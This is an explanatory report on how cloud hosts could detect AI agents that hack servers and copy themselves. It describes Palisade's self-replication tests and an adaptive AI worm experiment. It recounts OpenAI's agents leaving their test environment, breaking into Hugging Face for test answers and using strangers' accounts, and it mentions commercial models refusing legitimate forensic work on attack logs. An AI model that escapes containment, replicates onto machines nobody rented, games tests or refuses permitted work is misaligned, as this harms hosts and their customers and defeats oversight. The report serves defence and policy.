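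Models' hacking ability matters to hosts because an agent that can break into a server does not have to rent one. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. In 2026, it reported that the length was doubling every few months and that the pace had increased. Doubling every eight months would multiply the length by 2.8 in a year, while doubling every four months would multiply it by eight.

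### Copies on machines that nobody rented

Palisade Research tested that possibility in May 2026. Its researchers told agents to break into a machine, install an open-weight model and the software that runs it there, and get the copy working. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own files, so they copied one of the Qwen models.

| Model | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
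|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

The left-hand column shows the headline figures from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. GPT-5.4's rate falls by more than half when refusals are counted, but the researchers found that refusals were inconsistent, and anyone with an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

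In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from one machine to the next three times in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. The four machines belonged to three cloud companies and were on three continents. The researchers had rented all four, so nobody had cause to complain, and the run did not test how quickly a host would respond to a real break-in.

The targets were also easy. Each had one simple weakness and no defences, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. Outside the experiment, an agent would have to find a poorly protected server with a suitable GPU, which few servers on the public internet have. The researchers consider this the likely bottleneck.

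A larger experiment partly avoids that bottleneck. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, released an AI-driven worm, a program that copies itself between machines, into an isolated network. The network had 33 machines and imitated a company's, with servers, workstations and small connected devices. The worm used an open-weight model that fits on one GPU. Copies on machines without a GPU sent their model queries to copies on machines with one, so the worm could also spread to ordinary computers.

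The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 of the 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4 (61.8%). The longest chain of copies had seven generations. These rates are a poor guide to what would happen at a well-run company, because every machine had at least one known weakness and none ran active defences. But security teams could halt older worms, which carried a fixed set of attacks, by fixing the flaws those attacks used. This worm devised a new approach for each machine, and exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended.

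Even perfect customer checks by cloud companies would miss the worm, because it never becomes a customer. It runs on machines that other people own or rent, without opening an account, showing an identity document or paying a bill. It does not buy answers from a model provider either, so a provider's ban cannot stop it.

The host of a seized machine can still act, but it has to rely on detection, and the customer it would suspend is a victim. Cutting the machine's outside connections while leaving the owner's data intact would do less harm than closing the account. A cloud company is well placed to do this because it controls the software layer beneath its customers' machines. Guan and colleagues put their own safeguards in that layer because the worm could reach anything inside a machine and had several times rewritten its own code after failing.

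Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that the secret spread of a current large model would be easy to notice because it takes so much storage and computing. The largest model Palisade copied takes up about 119 gigabytes, and transferring it takes only 16 minutes on a connection of one gigabit per second. A transfer of that size would stand out at a company that hosts small websites, but less at one that rents out GPUs, where customers move such files every day.

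Hintze also tested far smaller replicators, with about 1.2 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Five of nine leading AI models wrote one that reproduced for at least two generations. These replicators would be easy to hide, but they could only copy themselves. Training an offspring on a useful model's knowledge took billions of tokens and days of GPU time, and transferred only part of that knowledge, so for now a capable agent has to copy the large model file.

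A host could also search for copies of the agent's model file. But thousands of legitimate customers use the same open-weight models, so a match would show only that a machine has a popular model on it. The agent's instructions would be a better clue, if the host were willing to read its customers' files.

The other difficulty is that agents can copy themselves faster than companies typically detect intrusions. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy, while companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry report that the researchers cite. A copy that lasted ten days and made one attempt an hour would make 240 attempts, so R would exceed 1 if more than one in 240 succeeded. Cleaning machines one at a time may not be enough, because surviving copies can break into them again. Matsuoka adds that restoring a machine from a backup can bring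 back whatever compromised it, if the agent could reach the backup.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of a host detecting agents is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had left their test environment and were looking for the test answers. Hugging Face faced the same task as any host with an unknown agent on its machines, although these agents did not spread copies of themselves.

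The activity lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions, according to a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). That is an average of one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days. Most of them failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). An agent can fail thousands of times and keep going, but each failure may leave a record that the defender can use.

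Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found the intrusion when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several signals that might have looked harmless separately. Staff then closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords and keys. They used AI agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events within hours, which the company said would usually take days.

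The agents were detected, but only after they had reached several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face then changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the earlier response was slower. The damage to users was limited. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test, and some records of search queries.

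Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial AI models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but the models refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands. This false positive obstructed the victim during an emergency. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on their own machines. This kept the stolen passwords in the logs inside the company and meant the investigators did not depend on a provider. The same independence makes a worm that uses an open-weight model hard to stop.

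Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was involved or who was running it. Its co-founder Clément Delangue later said the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

On 27 June, 12 days before the Hugging Face intrusion began, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents on its network, but staff on duty decided that the test did not need to stop (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords and keys that had turned up in its internal investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).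 The next day, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own (OpenAI, 2026).

Customer identity checks would not have shortened the search. The agents worked from a server at another cloud company, Modal Labs, that a customer had left open to the public, so a passport check would have identified that customer, who had no connection to the agents. OpenAI later said its agents had used four accounts at four outside services during the incident, including one to relay traffic and another to store data. All four accounts belonged to other people.

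### Rules on knowing cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed "know your customer" rules for cloud companies, modelled on those for banks. American providers and foreign resellers of their services would have had to verify each foreign customer's identity and collect their name, address, payment details, contact details and IP addresses. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks.

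The department accepted comments until 29 April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when the administration changed in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that the reporting duty was based on. He kept his own 2021 order, which was the basis for the identity checks, but the proposal appears never to have become final.

Even if it had, it would have added nothing in the case of OpenAI's agents, because American customers were exempt from verification. It might have helped investigators trace a foreign operator who rented American servers under a real name, but a foreign operator could have avoided the check by renting from a company outside the United States or paying an American to open the account.

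A newer US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A data centre therefore has to find out enough about its large customers to know whether it needs a licence. This is narrower than a general identity check because it depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing. The rule would not cover a $5 server with no such chip, or an American or European operator's fleet.

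India has gone further, requiring data centres and cloud companies since 2022 to record customers' verified names, addresses and reasons for using the service, and to keep the records for five years after the customer leaves. The rule also covers VPN companies, which sell private internet connections. ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark removed their servers from India rather than keep these records, but continued to serve Indian customers from abroad.

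### Cost, privacy and hosts that ignore complaints

Identity checks are easier to justify for GPUs than for small servers. If verifying a customer costs $2, a host that charges $5 a month would spend 40% of the first month's income on it, while a company that charges $1.50 an hour for a GPU would recover it in 80 minutes. Small-server customers also include students, hobbyists and charities who may not want to send a passport to publish a web page.

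If strict checks applied only to GPU rentals, agents could still run on small servers, but those agents usually depend on a model provider, which can ban their operator. To avoid that ban, an operator needs a GPU to run a model themselves. Operators who own a GPU or take over someone else's avoid both controls, so the checks would mainly affect those who have to rent.

Identity checks threaten privacy mainly because hosts store the records. A journalist in exile or a dissident group may have good reasons to rent a server anonymously, and if a host keeps copies of their passports, thieves could steal them or a government could demand them. A host could reduce the risk by recording that a customer passed a check and deleting the document, though this would leave investigators with less information. Monitoring can also invade privacy. Traffic volumes reveal little about what a customer is doing,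 but searching disks for an agent's instructions would expose everything else stored there.

Stricter hosts also drive some operators to companies that ignore complaints, known as bulletproof hosts. Because these hosts have bad reputations, emails from an agent running there may go to spam folders, and websites may refuse to let it register. This is much less of an obstacle for an agent that only needs somewhere to store files or run a model.

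When a host will not act, the networks that connect it to the internet can cut it off, along with any honest customers. In November 2008, two network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian host where spammers kept the servers that controlled large numbers of hijacked computers. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately, but it was back to its earlier level by March 2009, after the spammers had moved their control servers elsewhere.
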